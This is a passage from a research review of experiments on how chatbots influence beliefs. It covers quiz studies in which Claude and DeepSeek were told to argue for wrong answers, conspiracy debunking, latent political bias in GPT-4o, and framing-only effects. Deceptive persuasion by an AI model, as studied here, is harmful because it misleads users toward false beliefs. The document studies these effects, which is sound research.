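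One sentence in the paper contradicts this account by reporting that, across all four experiments, participants rated the AI higher after debunking, by 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.09 for trust. The abstract, the separate results for the first two experiments and the discussion all report higher ratings after bunking. "Debunking" is probably a mistake for "bunking", because the numbers are close to those from the first two experiments, where ratings favoured bunking by 0.09 for trust and by an average of about 0.25 for the other four measures. If so, people's impressions of a chatbot are a poor guide to whether it is misleading them.

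### Right and wrong quiz answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid participants for correct answers. This gave participants a reason to resist bad arguments, whereas people who chat about a conspiracy theory lose nothing by being wrong. Each participant took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some took it alone, and others chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.

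For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned a bonus when participants chose the answer they had argued for. Participants knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its advice "may or may not be helpful". They weren't allowed to search the web.

| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
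|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for a falsehood. Truthful persuasion had fewer answers to change, because people working alone were wrong only 29.8 percent of the time. It removed 41 percent of those errors (12.2 ÷ 29.8), while deceptive persuasion removed 22 percent of the correct answers (15.1 ÷ 70.2). Truthful persuasion therefore had the larger effect relative to the room for change, probably because many people already knew the right answer and had good reason to keep it.

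A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracies. People got 75.3 percent right working alone, 83.6 percent when DeepSeek argued for the right answer, and 57.8 percent when it argued for the wrong one. The harm from deception is therefore not specific to Claude, and it does not depend on people being able to say whatever they like without consequence.

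The share of participants who went along with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or about 14 points between the first question and the last. Claude's influence when it argued for right answers didn't decline significantly, and neither did the influence of human persuaders, whether they argued for right or wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also found that people went along with Claude less often after they had remained at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. The rate was 72.6 percent before such an experience and 60.5 percent afterwards. There was no similar drop after a human had argued for the wrong answer.

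Participants therefore seem to have learned that this chatbot was unreliable. The quiz made this easier to learn than most conversations would, because it mixed good and bad advice on questions where people sometimes knew the answer. In a single chat about a conspiracy theory, people have few such chances to notice that the model is wrong.

Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. It also used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and people complied more with persuaders who used them. The researchers suggest that Claude's confident style explains part of its advantage. But the experiment didn't vary confidence separately, and DeepSeek was less persuasive overall than Claude even though it used such words more often.

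In both the quiz and the conspiracy experiments, a model's instructions largely determined whether it helped or misled people. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people who used chatbots to research political issues. They came to believe true statements more and misinformation less, by about as much as people who searched the internet themselves.

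### What pooled estimates can add

Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg run the AI Trials Observatory, a regularly updated review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Velez and colleagues compared their own result with the 0.45 standard deviations from its November 2026 release, which is the average reduction in conspiracy belief across nine trials. That is less than half the 1.06 that Costello and colleagues report for debunking in their first experiment, but range restriction inflates the 1.06, as it did the 1.19 for bunking. With a spread of 25 points, the 1.06 would be about 0.48.

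The pooled figure covers reductions in belief, so it doesn't show whether bunking works as well. But it makes it less likely that the debunking results are a quirk of one sample or of experiments without a control group. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Compared with a chat about something else, debunking chats reduced belief by 7.0 points (0.38 standard deviations) and 7.5 points (0.37 standard deviations). They also reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of the known facts did.

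Almost nothing was known about the gunman at the time of the Trump experiment. The model relied less on evidence than it did with older conspiracy theories, and more on asking questions and urging people not to draw conclusions too early. A chatbot can therefore weaken a false belief by means other than presenting facts. These experiments tested only debunking, so they don't show whether a chatbot could strengthen a false belief with as little material.

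The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarises a broader meta-analysis of AI-generated misinformation by the International Panel on the Information Environment. The meta-analysis combined 60 effects from 24 publications and 33,801 participants. People in more recent studies judged AI-generated text to be more accurate and credible than people in earlier studies did. These judgements do not show whether the text changed anyone's beliefs.

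## Framing-only influence: what it is and why these studies do not isolate it

A chatbot could also influence people without lying or openly taking a side. If someone asks about a historic strike, the chatbot has to choose which events to put first and whether to call the strike a walkout, a shutdown or something else. These choices are called framing, and framing-only influence is a change of opinion caused by framing alone, with the facts held constant and accurate and no side openly taken. The experiments on partisan chatbots and false claims can't show how strong this influence is, because they changed framing together with other things.

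### Rewording a fact and changing the emphasis

Equivalence framing means describing the same fact in logically equivalent ways. In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. A second group chose between the same options described as deaths, so that 400 people would die for certain under the programme, while the gamble had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of the second group chose the certain option.

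In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost affects them less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the certain option. Likewise, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble.

Emphasis framing means stressing different aspects of a subject. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people may judge differently depending on whether a speaker treats it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Both considerations are relevant, but switching from one to the other changes what the speaker says, not just the wording.

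Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing broadly enough to cover emphasis, as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable in a way that promotes a view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is in the wrong or what to do about it. His example is American news that used a "cold war" frame to present certain foreign civil wars as problems, communist rebels as their cause, the rebels' aggression as immoral and US support for the other side as the remedy. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text doesn't show that the frame influenced readers, because they bring their own ideas to the text.

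Scholars disagree about whether emphasis should count as framing. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, object that emphasis changes what a text tells people as well as how it tells them. An article about free speech may win more support for the rally than one about public safety because it contains a better argument. The three researchers want their field to stop using "framing" as a general label and to separate equivalence from emphasis.

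Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, accept a broad definition more readily. They argue that framing is unavoidable, since every message has to take some form, and that people often respond to it sensibly because different wordings convey different information. This could be true even of the disease problem, where "200 people will be saved" leaves readers to work out what happens to the other 400.

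Equivalence alone is too narrow a standard for studying chatbots. It works for survival rates and unemployment figures, but nobody can write two logically equivalent histories of a strike that differ in any interesting way. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman note that even in political science, almost none of the framing research has used equivalent descriptions of real problems and possible solutions. The definition of framing-only influence therefore allows two texts to stress different aspects as long as they contain the same facts. Requiring the same facts removes much of the problem that Cacciatore and colleagues identify, because neither text has evidence the other lacks. They could still object that a text that puts its best evidence first is a better argument.

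### Two accounts of one strike

Shu and colleagues used the Seattle General Strike of 1919 as one of their test events. The two accounts below are illustrations written for comparison, not texts from their experiment. The facts come from Gold's short encyclopedia history, *The Seattle General Strike of 1919*.

This account stresses cooperation:

> On 6 February 1919, 65,000 union members in Seattle walked out in support of shipyard workers seeking higher pay. Striking cooks provided hot meals, drivers delivered milk and hospital laundry, and unarmed war veterans patrolled the streets. The walkout left 40,000 other employees idle, and the unions refused to let the city's electric utility run at full capacity. The strike ended on 11 February, after the mayor threatened to bring in the National Guard and national union officers withheld funds. The shipyard workers did not win their raise.

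This one stresses disruption:

> On 6 February 1919, a strike by 65,000 union members in Seattle left 40,000 other employees idle. The unions refused to let the city's electric utility run at full capacity, and the mayor threatened to bring in the National Guard. National union officers withheld funds, and the strike ended on 11 February without winning the raise demanded by the shipyard workers it supported. During the shutdown, striking cooks provided hot meals, drivers delivered milk and hospital laundry, and unarmed war veterans patrolled the streets.

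Both accounts are about 90 words long, and neither includes a judgment on whether the strike was justified. The first covers why people went on strike and how they looked after the city before it gets to the harm. The second begins with the harm and ends with the meals. The wording also changes, so that workers "seeking" a raise in the first account "demanded" one in the second, and a walkout becomes a shutdown.

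The two accounts don't match perfectly, though. The mayor made his threat because of the dispute over electricity. The disruption account mentions the threat right beside the dispute, so the connection is easy to see. The cooperation account mentions it later, next to the end of the strike, where it could look like a plain attempt to break the strike. A strict checker might say that the disruption account gives the reason for the threat and the cooperation account leaves it out.

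### Where framing-only influence ends

Suppose the disruption account left out the meals, milk and laundry. Entman would call that framing, since he thinks what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. But its influence would not be framing-only, because readers of the two accounts would have different information, which could explain any difference in their opinions.

An experiment that forbids omissions isolates framing better but covers less of what models do, because they leave things out whenever they summarise. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article along a chain of 100 copies of Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, each told to share the important parts with the next. Of 26 details in the original, an average of 8.8 survived. Names and places lasted better than quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt. Across their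 experiments, people found text that had been through such a chain more credible than the original, but less balanced. Most text goes through far fewer than 100 relays, although the steepest losses came within the first 20.

Loaded words are harder to classify. "Walkout" and "shutdown" can refer to the same event, and a fact-checker who accepted one would probably accept the other, so exchanging them counts as framing-only. Seattle's mayor, Ole Hanson, called the strike Bolshevik, after the party that had taken power in Russia in 1917. Repeating his word would add a claim about the strikers' aims, which could be false, so that change would not be framing-only. Calling the strikers a "mob" would not be framing-only either, because the word openly condemns them.

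Small differences in wording can change people's answers even when they seem to add no information. Druckman cites surveys from the 1970s in which 44 to 48 percent of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22 percent would "forbid" it. Most people would probably say the two mean the same thing, but Flusberg and colleagues' view implies that "forbid" may convey something extra, such as a harsher kind of ban. If so, even this pair would not hold the information constant.

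Entman also counts a text's choice of sources as a sign of its frame. One account of the strike might quote a plasterer who feared his union would be next if the metalworkers lost, while another might quote the mayor on Bolshevism. Both quotations could be accurate, but each would give readers an argument missing from the other account, so this comparison isn't framing-only. The comparison would be framing-only if both accounts quoted both men and differed only in whom they quoted last. A text that quotes only one side also comes close to advocacy, because its sources can argue for a position that the text itself never states.

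True statements arranged to imply a falsehood are the most difficult case. An example is "Troops arrived in Seattle, the mayor hired 2,400 special deputies, and the authorities arrested 39 members of a radical union." Every part is true, but many readers would infer that there was a riot. The strike was peaceful, and the 39 arrests came after it ended. This is called paltering, and it doesn't count as framing-only influence, because a false belief about what happened could be causing the change of opinion.

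Scholars could reasonably disagree with that verdict, because accuracy can be judged by what a sentence states or by what readers conclude from it. The example is accurate by the first standard, but by the second it could mislead a newcomer and not a historian. Researchers can partly avoid the dispute by asking readers factual questions afterwards. If one version leaves more people believing that the strike was violent, the two versions didn't convey the same facts.

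### Why the existing comparisons leave a gap

In the partisan experiments, the instructions could change a chatbot's position, the facts it selected, its wording and perhaps its errors all at once. The measured result combines them:

observed shift = stance + selection + framing + error + interactions

We can't tell from a chatbot's total effect alone how much of it came from framing. If a partisan chatbot moved people by 10 points, framing might account for 8 of those points or none.

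The misinformation experiments don't isolate framing either. Goldstein and colleagues compared propaganda with no article at all, so their result combines the effect of the claims with the effect of the arguments for them. Comparing chatbots with and without the truth constraint shows, at best, how much the freedom to invent evidence adds. Both versions framed their material to support a conclusion, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of framing.

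The total effect sets an upper limit on the effect of framing only if nothing else included in it reduces persuasion. An obvious political stance can make people wary, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warnings about bias made a model less persuasive. If people resist a stance they can see, slanted text without one might change their views more than a partisan chatbot does. It might also change them much less, because it gives people no conclusion to adopt.

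A few designs come closer to isolating framing. Dash and colleagues varied only the wording of false claims, and *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* shows that researchers can vary a chatbot's emphasis while keeping its facts the same.

Shu and colleagues make a related criticism, that research on AI persuasion "overlooks" latent bias, the slant in a model's default output that nobody asked for. Their abstract more cautiously calls influence through latent framing "relatively understudied", which is more accurate because they cite earlier work on models' political leanings and voters. Latent bias also differs from framing, because it concerns where a slant comes from, while framing is one way a slant can appear in a text. A model's default answer could also be slanted because it contains an error or leaves something out.

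In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, the liberal and conservative chatbots stressed different aspects of a city budget, but they also recommended different priorities. Because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots, not to frames, the experiment can't separate the effect of framing from that of the recommendations. Comparing conversations that used a frame heavily with those that used it lightly wouldn't solve this, because what a participant wrote could affect both the chatbot's emphasis and the final budget.

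The truth-constrained experiment by Costello and colleagues is a more serious challenge, because GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories even when told to use only accurate claims. But the model was still arguing for a conclusion and could pick whichever facts supported it. Participants could also see which conclusion it was arguing for, while someone reading a slanted history may not notice that the text favors one.

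### What a clean test would need

Researchers could start with a list of verified facts and require every version of a text to include all of them and no others. The versions would match in length and reading difficulty, and none could state or recommend a position. Fact-checkers would verify each sentence, and readers would take a short quiz to reveal any false impressions. Raters who didn't know the purpose of the study would confirm that the versions differed in slant.

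Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, used a similar design to test language models instead of people. They had decision problems rewritten in different frames, filtered the results for factual accuracy and compared them with plain paraphrases. Rewriting a problem to stress a particular value changed 36 to 47 percent of decisions, on average, in each of three small open models, compared with 18 to 22 percent for plain paraphrases. Without the paraphrases, the researchers could have mistaken ordinary sensitivity to wording for an effect of framing.

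An experiment on people needs a similar safeguard, because any two texts differ in accidental ways. Using several differently worded texts for each slant would make it less likely that one unusually vivid sentence produced the result. People can also disagree about whether two texts state the same facts. In one of the study's examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A critic could say that this drops the claim of harm instead of reframing it.

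To separate the effect of framing from that of falsehood, researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four kinds of text. Each text would stress either cooperation or disruption, and would either be fully accurate or contain the same false claim, for example that the shipyard workers won their raise. The table gives invented average levels of support for strikes on a 0–100 scale.

| Slant | Accurate text | Text with the false fact |
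|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 54 | 60 |
| Disruption | 50 | 55 |

The framing-only effect is the difference between the two accurate texts, 54 − 50 = 4 points. The false fact adds 6 points with one slant and 5 with the other, an average of 5.5. The slants differ by 5 points when the fact is false and by 4 when it is true, so the interaction is 1 point, which would mean the falsehood slightly strengthens the framing effect.

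Comparing two opposite slants avoids the need for a perfectly neutral text, which may not exist. But it doesn't show which slant influenced people, so another group could read nothing or only a bare list of the facts. Researchers could also add a sentence endorsing the strike to a random half of the texts. That would show whether an open stance increases the effect of a slant or makes people resist it.

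If answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the main comparison would need about 400 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point framing effect. Detecting the 1-point interaction would take about 12,600 per group, because the effect is smaller and its estimate combines the sampling error of all four groups. A study of ordinary size could therefore be large enough to measure framing-only influence but too small to show whether falsehood strengthens it.

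Holding the facts constant can also make the texts less realistic. Studying a model's latent bias requires text that it produced without instructions to slant it, and two such texts will rarely contain the same facts. Editing them to match could remove some of the slant under study. Researchers could test the texts both before and after editing, to measure how much a model's ordinary answers influence people and how much of that influence remains once the facts are the same.

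## Experiments with accurate but slanted text

A few experiments have come close to testing the influence of framing alone. Researchers showed people slanted text that was accurate or mostly accurate, then asked for their opinions. In some experiments, they told a model to slant the text. In others, they looked for the effect of latent bias, a model's default slant when the prompt doesn't ask for one.

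### Where a default slant comes from

Latent bias can enter a model at several stages of training. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) traced part of it to instruction tuning, a late stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They asked three models (Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5), before and after this tuning, to support or oppose policies taken from two large surveys of American voters. The models mostly landed near the political centre before tuning, but afterwards all three gave answers fairly close to those of strong Democrats.

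Unlike survey questions, most questions to a chatbot don't force a choice, so the researchers also gave five newer models political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT. A panel of three other models judged the answers to 883 of these questions and classed 64 to 80 percent of them as neutral, depending on the model that wrote them. Among the rest, liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model. The gap was 7 percent of all answers for Grok and 24 percent for a Mistral model. These figures are rough because the judges agreed with each other only modestly. They suggest that default answers lean liberal overall, but that a typical answer has no slant obvious enough for another model to detect.

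Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the phrase "political bias" because it implies a departure from neutrality, which has no agreed definition. This also matters for experiments, because any comparison text may itself be slanted.

Latent bias can also be hard to distinguish from prompting bias. Shu and colleagues count slants that developers introduce on purpose as latent, and their example is the racist material that Grok posted in July 2025. But Grok posted it after a change to its instructions, so under this report's definition it was prompting bias.

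### Four versions of two events

Shu and colleagues used Wikipedia as their comparison. They randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read about two events, the Seattle General Strike and the protests of the Third World Liberation Front. The Front was a coalition of student groups whose campaign, which began in 1968, led universities to create ethnic studies departments.

Each person read either Wikipedia's account of both events or one of three versions written by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a set of survey questions with the answers a liberal or a conservative would give. They did not ask the model to persuade readers in any of the versions.

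After each summary, participants gave their views on related current issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice causes. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
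| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the results were similar for each event on its own. The default effect is small, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step along the scale and nobody else moving. Shu and colleagues describe it as a shift from a moderate stance to leaning towards a somewhat liberal one. The average crossed 3.5, halfway between those two answers, but it started at 3.47.

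The estimate of the default effect is also imprecise. If the four groups were about equal, each had roughly 478 people, which gives every *d* in the table a margin of about plus or minus 0.13. The default effect could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to 0.27, and the interval for the conservative effect only just excludes zero. An experiment would need about 800 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.14, and with 478 the chance is nearer 60 percent. Significant results from experiments with limited power tend to overestimate the effect, so a repeat would more likely find a smaller default effect than a larger one.

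### No single group moved

The researchers also estimated the effects separately for liberal, moderate and conservative readers. The liberal version moved each group by 0.18 to 0.21 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives, who moved 0.17 points to the right. The default version had no significant effect on any group.

This last result looks like a contradiction, since the same default summaries had a significant effect overall. Sample size can explain it. Suppose each group made up a third of the sample, so that about 160 people per group read each version. An effect of 0.14 would then reach significance in any one group only about 24 percent of the time, and all three groups would miss it with a probability of:

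0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.44

So the pattern is unsurprising even if the default summaries moved everyone slightly.

Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect. It moderately favored no effect in each ideological group. This is harder to reconcile with the overall result, because an effect that is exactly zero in every group must also be zero on average. The people who read the default version may have happened to be slightly more liberal to begin with, which would distort the overall comparison of averages much more than comparisons within ideological groups. The evidence for the default effect is therefore weaker than its *p*-value suggests.

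The evidence that the conservative version did not move liberals is firmer, since the Bayesian analysis strongly favoured no effect. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have worked against the model's own political lean and produced less effective text. Liberal readers may also have resisted the text, as theories of motivated reasoning predict, though conservatives showed no such resistance to the liberal version.

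### How closely the texts matched

To attribute these shifts to framing, we would need to know that the texts differed in nothing else. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives the best available account of whether they did. It appears to describe the same experiment, with the same events, the same four kinds of summary and the same final sample of 1,912, but it reports what readers learned instead of their opinions.

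The researchers lightly cut the Wikipedia articles to match the length of the AI summaries, taking care to keep the core information.

The versions were only partly matched on facts. The researchers had ChatGPT write six multiple-choice questions per event that a reader could answer from any of the four versions, checked the questions and summaries by hand, and used three of the questions. Every version therefore contained the facts behind those three questions. But the summaries were about six to eight paragraphs long, which leaves room for dozens of other facts. A model answering as a conservative might mention the cost of a strike to local businesses where the liberal version mentions the workers' wages, and the versions would then differ in facts as well as framing.

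The AI summaries had shorter sentences than the Wikipedia text and scored as more readable on two standard indices. People who read the default summaries also answered more of the factual questions correctly than people who read Wikipedia (*d* = 0.48), an effect more than three times as large as the default summaries' effect on opinion. Part of the effect on opinion could therefore come from clarity. Someone who understands why the shipyard workers wanted a raise may feel more warmly about strikes, even if the text has no slant.

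Clarity can't explain the results for the conservative version, though. Its readers tended to do slightly better on the questions than readers of the other two AI versions, and their opinions still moved right.

For this reason, the most informative comparison is between the liberal and conservative versions. The same model wrote both, so their style should differ less, and the comparison doesn't require either to be neutral. Their readers differed by 0.31 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the political slant of an account can influence readers even when the model isn't told to persuade. But the two versions may also have differed in their facts, and with only one text of each kind per event, part of the difference between readers could come from accidents of wording.

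The researchers also told a randomly chosen half of the participants whether their summaries came from an AI or from people. In that half, the comparison with Wikipedia combines the effect of the text with the effect of the label. The labels did not significantly affect what people learned, but they may have affected opinions differently.

### Which text was slanted?

The default effect alone can't show whether GPT-4o leans left or Wikipedia's articles lean right. Karell and colleagues say they don't consider Wikipedia, or any source, unbiased.

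The two framed versions offer another reference point. Halfway between their averages is:

(3.67 + 3.36) ÷ 2 ≈ 3.52

The default version's readers were about 0.05 points to the left of that, and Wikipedia's were about 0.05 points to the right, so by this measure the two sources lean equally in opposite directions. The measure is poor because it assumes that the liberal and conservative instructions were equally strong, and differences of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. But it shows how much the label "liberal" depends on treating Wikipedia as the centre.

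Shu and colleagues have separate evidence that GPT-4o leans left. In supplementary analyses, its default summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, tended to have a liberal framing, even without the instruction to act as a historian. This makes a slant in GPT-4o the more likely explanation, but it doesn't show that summaries of those other events would change readers' opinions.

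The choice of events probably matters too. Karell and colleagues picked events that most Americans know little about, so that the summaries could teach readers something. People with no view of the Third World Liberation Front have little to compare with the first account they read. Readers of a summary of the September 11 attacks would already know much more about the event.

### Talking to a model with no instructions to persuade

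Most people encounter a model's default slant in conversation. Shu and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Hidden Persuaders* by Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), which examined the influence of models' political leanings on voters who talked with uninstructed models. Free conversation is a realistic test, but researchers don't control the content. The model's facts, errors and opinions can vary along with its emphasis, and so can the questions people ask.

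Aldahoul and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 1,523 Americans. Each participant considered four policy proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For some proposals, participants only said whether they supported or opposed them. For others, they first chatted with a model for three minutes.

The researchers had already measured each model's leaning on each topic by having it answer survey questions as if it were a voter. They used the most conservative and the most liberal models for each topic. In the "explicit" chats, the model had a hidden instruction to argue its side. In the "base" chats, the same model was told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Another group chatted with a model that had to present both sides.

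The hidden instruction moved people's answers 10.6 percentage points further towards the model's side than a base chat did. The base chats had no detectable effect. The odds ratio for taking the conservative side after a chat with a conservative rather than a liberal model was 0.98 (95 percent interval 0.82 to 1.17), and the estimated shift was −0.2 points.

This is a more useful null result than most, because the interval is fairly narrow. A standard formula converts its upper end into standard deviations:

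*d* ≈ ln(1.17) × √3 ÷ π ≈ 0.09

If people do move towards whichever model they talk to, the data suggest that the gap between a more conservative and a more liberal model is at most about a tenth of a standard deviation.

That comparison would miss a lean that all the models share, because such a lean would affect both groups equally. But the researchers also compared each kind of base chat with a baseline of people who had the balanced chat or no chat. Neither differed from the baseline, with odds ratios of 0.97 and 0.99. The intervals allow a shared shift to the left of about 0.12 standard deviations, which is close to the 0.14 that Shu and colleagues found for default summaries. Both experiments are therefore compatible with a small effect of ordinary AI answers, and the conversation experiment is also compatible with no effect.

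There are reasons to expect a weaker effect in the chats. Gun control and taxes are familiar subjects, and many people have settled views on them. A choice between support and oppose doesn't capture a shift from strong to mild opposition. In 391 cases, the participant waited out the three minutes without sending a message, but excluding those cases hardly changed the result (odds ratio 1.02).

It is also uncertain how slanted the base chats were. A model that picks the conservative answer when told to play a voter may give a balanced account when someone asks it about police funding. Aldahoul and colleagues report that 50 percent of base chats and 60 percent of explicit ones "ended on" the model's side, but this could describe either the model's answers or the participants' replies. If the base chats were mostly balanced, the experiment shows that ordinary chats on these topics do little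 harm, but not that slanted answers have no effect on the people who get them.

### The same search results with a different summary

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, controlled the information much more tightly. In April 2025, they showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

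The summary drew entirely on the twelve results, so people with a summary had no facts on their page that the control group lacked. They saw some of those facts twice because the summary repeated them in one place.

On a six-point scale, the benefit summaries made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than no summary (*d* = 0.25), and the harm summaries made them 0.40 points less favourable (*d* = −0.27). The two groups of readers ended up about half a standard deviation apart. The harm summaries also changed people's intentions and policy support by a little over 0.2 standard deviations each. The benefit summaries had no significant effect on intentions or policy support, although the difference between the two kinds of summary was also not significant.

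A second comparison in the experiment comes even closer to isolating framing, because only the summary's position differed. Some participants saw the summary at the top of the page and others saw it in the middle. Moving a harm summary to the top made attitudes 0.26 points less favourable (*d* = −0.17). For benefit summaries, the shift was 0.15 points (*d* = 0.10) and not significant. Together, the two shifts were significant (*p* = .021). Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

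Order is one part of framing, and changing it alone changed attitudes in this experiment. The result doesn't meet the earlier definition of framing-only influence, because some of the text was inaccurate, and Xu and colleagues debriefed the participants whose pages contained false information. A false claim about raw milk may benefit more than a true one from appearing at the top.

Participants given identical pages also may not have taken in the same information. They could read the summary and skip the results, as many people do with a real search engine, and so see only one side of the debate. Average time on the page was about the same with and without a summary, so time spent on the summary probably replaced time spent on the results. For participants who skipped the results, the summary worked by selecting facts as well as by stressing them.

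The slant in this experiment came from a prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure how far search summaries lean by default. The results give some support to the idea that people are more open to influence on unfamiliar subjects, since the benefit summaries had a larger effect on people who said they knew less about the topic. The harm summaries showed no such pattern for attitudes. People also rated their familiarity after seeing the page, which could have changed their answers.

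### When a summary changes the tone of a review

The largest effect comes from an experiment on shopping. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that summaries by several models changed the sentiment of the original text in 26 percent of cases, for instance from neutral to positive. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people in the same team's shopping experiment read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Participants said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases after reading a summary and 52 percent after reading an original review.

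The gap is 32 percentage points, which means purchases were about 62 percent more likely (84 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.62). But the university and the paper's abstract both say people were 32 percent more likely to buy.

In a reply to reviewers, Alessa and colleagues explain that they used summaries in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review positive, so this is not the effect of an average summary. The first version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, reports that four models made this change in only about 4 percent of their summaries of Amazon reviews. The most common change was from positive to neutral, at 6 to 7 percent for three of the models and 21 percent for the fourth. If people respond to sentiment as the experiment suggests, these summaries might on balance make products less attractive.

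The researchers report a chi-square of 78, which with these percentages implies roughly 660 choices, or nine or ten per person. The test treats every choice as independent, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other, so it overstates the certainty of the result. Using a method that can allow for repeated answers from the same person, the researchers found a smaller effect on the price people were willing to pay, a rise of 4.5 percent.

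These summaries were inaccurate, because a summary that makes a complaint sound like praise misreports the review even if each sentence is true of the product. The experiment shows that people act on a summary's tone when they can't see the original, but it can't show how tone would affect them if the summary had kept the complaints.

### How large the influence is

The table gives the main comparisons in standard deviations. The figures for conversations and reviews are approximate because they were converted from odds ratios and percentages.

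| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations | What differed besides emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, default summary against Wikipedia | 0.14 | Readability, probably some facts |
| Shu and colleagues, liberal against conservative summary | 0.4 | Probably some facts |
| Aldahoul and colleagues, conservative against liberal model, no instruction to persuade | 0 (at most about 0.1) | Everything the model and user said |
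| Xu and colleagues, benefit against harm summary | 0.5 | Which claims people saw twice, some false |
| Xu and colleagues, summary at the top against the middle | 0.10 to 0.17 | Nothing, but some claims were false |
| Alessa and colleagues, altered summary against original review | 0.9 | Accuracy |

In two preregistered experiments on different subjects, with about 2,000 people each, deliberately slanted text shifted opinions by about 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations compared with Wikipedia or no summary. The difference between opposite slants was 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Because the two experiments agree, it is fairly certain that an effect exists. Both used GPT-4o and measured opinions immediately after a single reading.

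The effect of a model's default slant is plausibly between zero and a little under 0.3, and more likely in the lower half. Only one of the two large experiments detected an effect, and it disappeared when the researchers analyzed each ideological group separately. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Daniel Karell, the senior researcher on the history study, calls the effects "modest" but says they could compound if someone uses chatbots often. That is possible, but a single-session experiment can't test it.

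None of these comparisons held a full set of accurate facts constant while changing the emphasis and wording, so how much framing alone influences people can only be guessed. The closest measurement is the effect of moving a summary up the page, which was 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, but it comes from one experiment in which some of the claims were false.

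## Whether the effects survive warnings and ordinary use

Most of the effects so far come from study participants who were paid to read a text or chat about it and had little reason to suspect it. Outside an experiment, people may hear that a chatbot favours the other party, and they mostly use it for subjects other than politics.

### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested warnings on 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed not to fabricate evidence, argued for three rounds in favor of the view that most academic economists hold.

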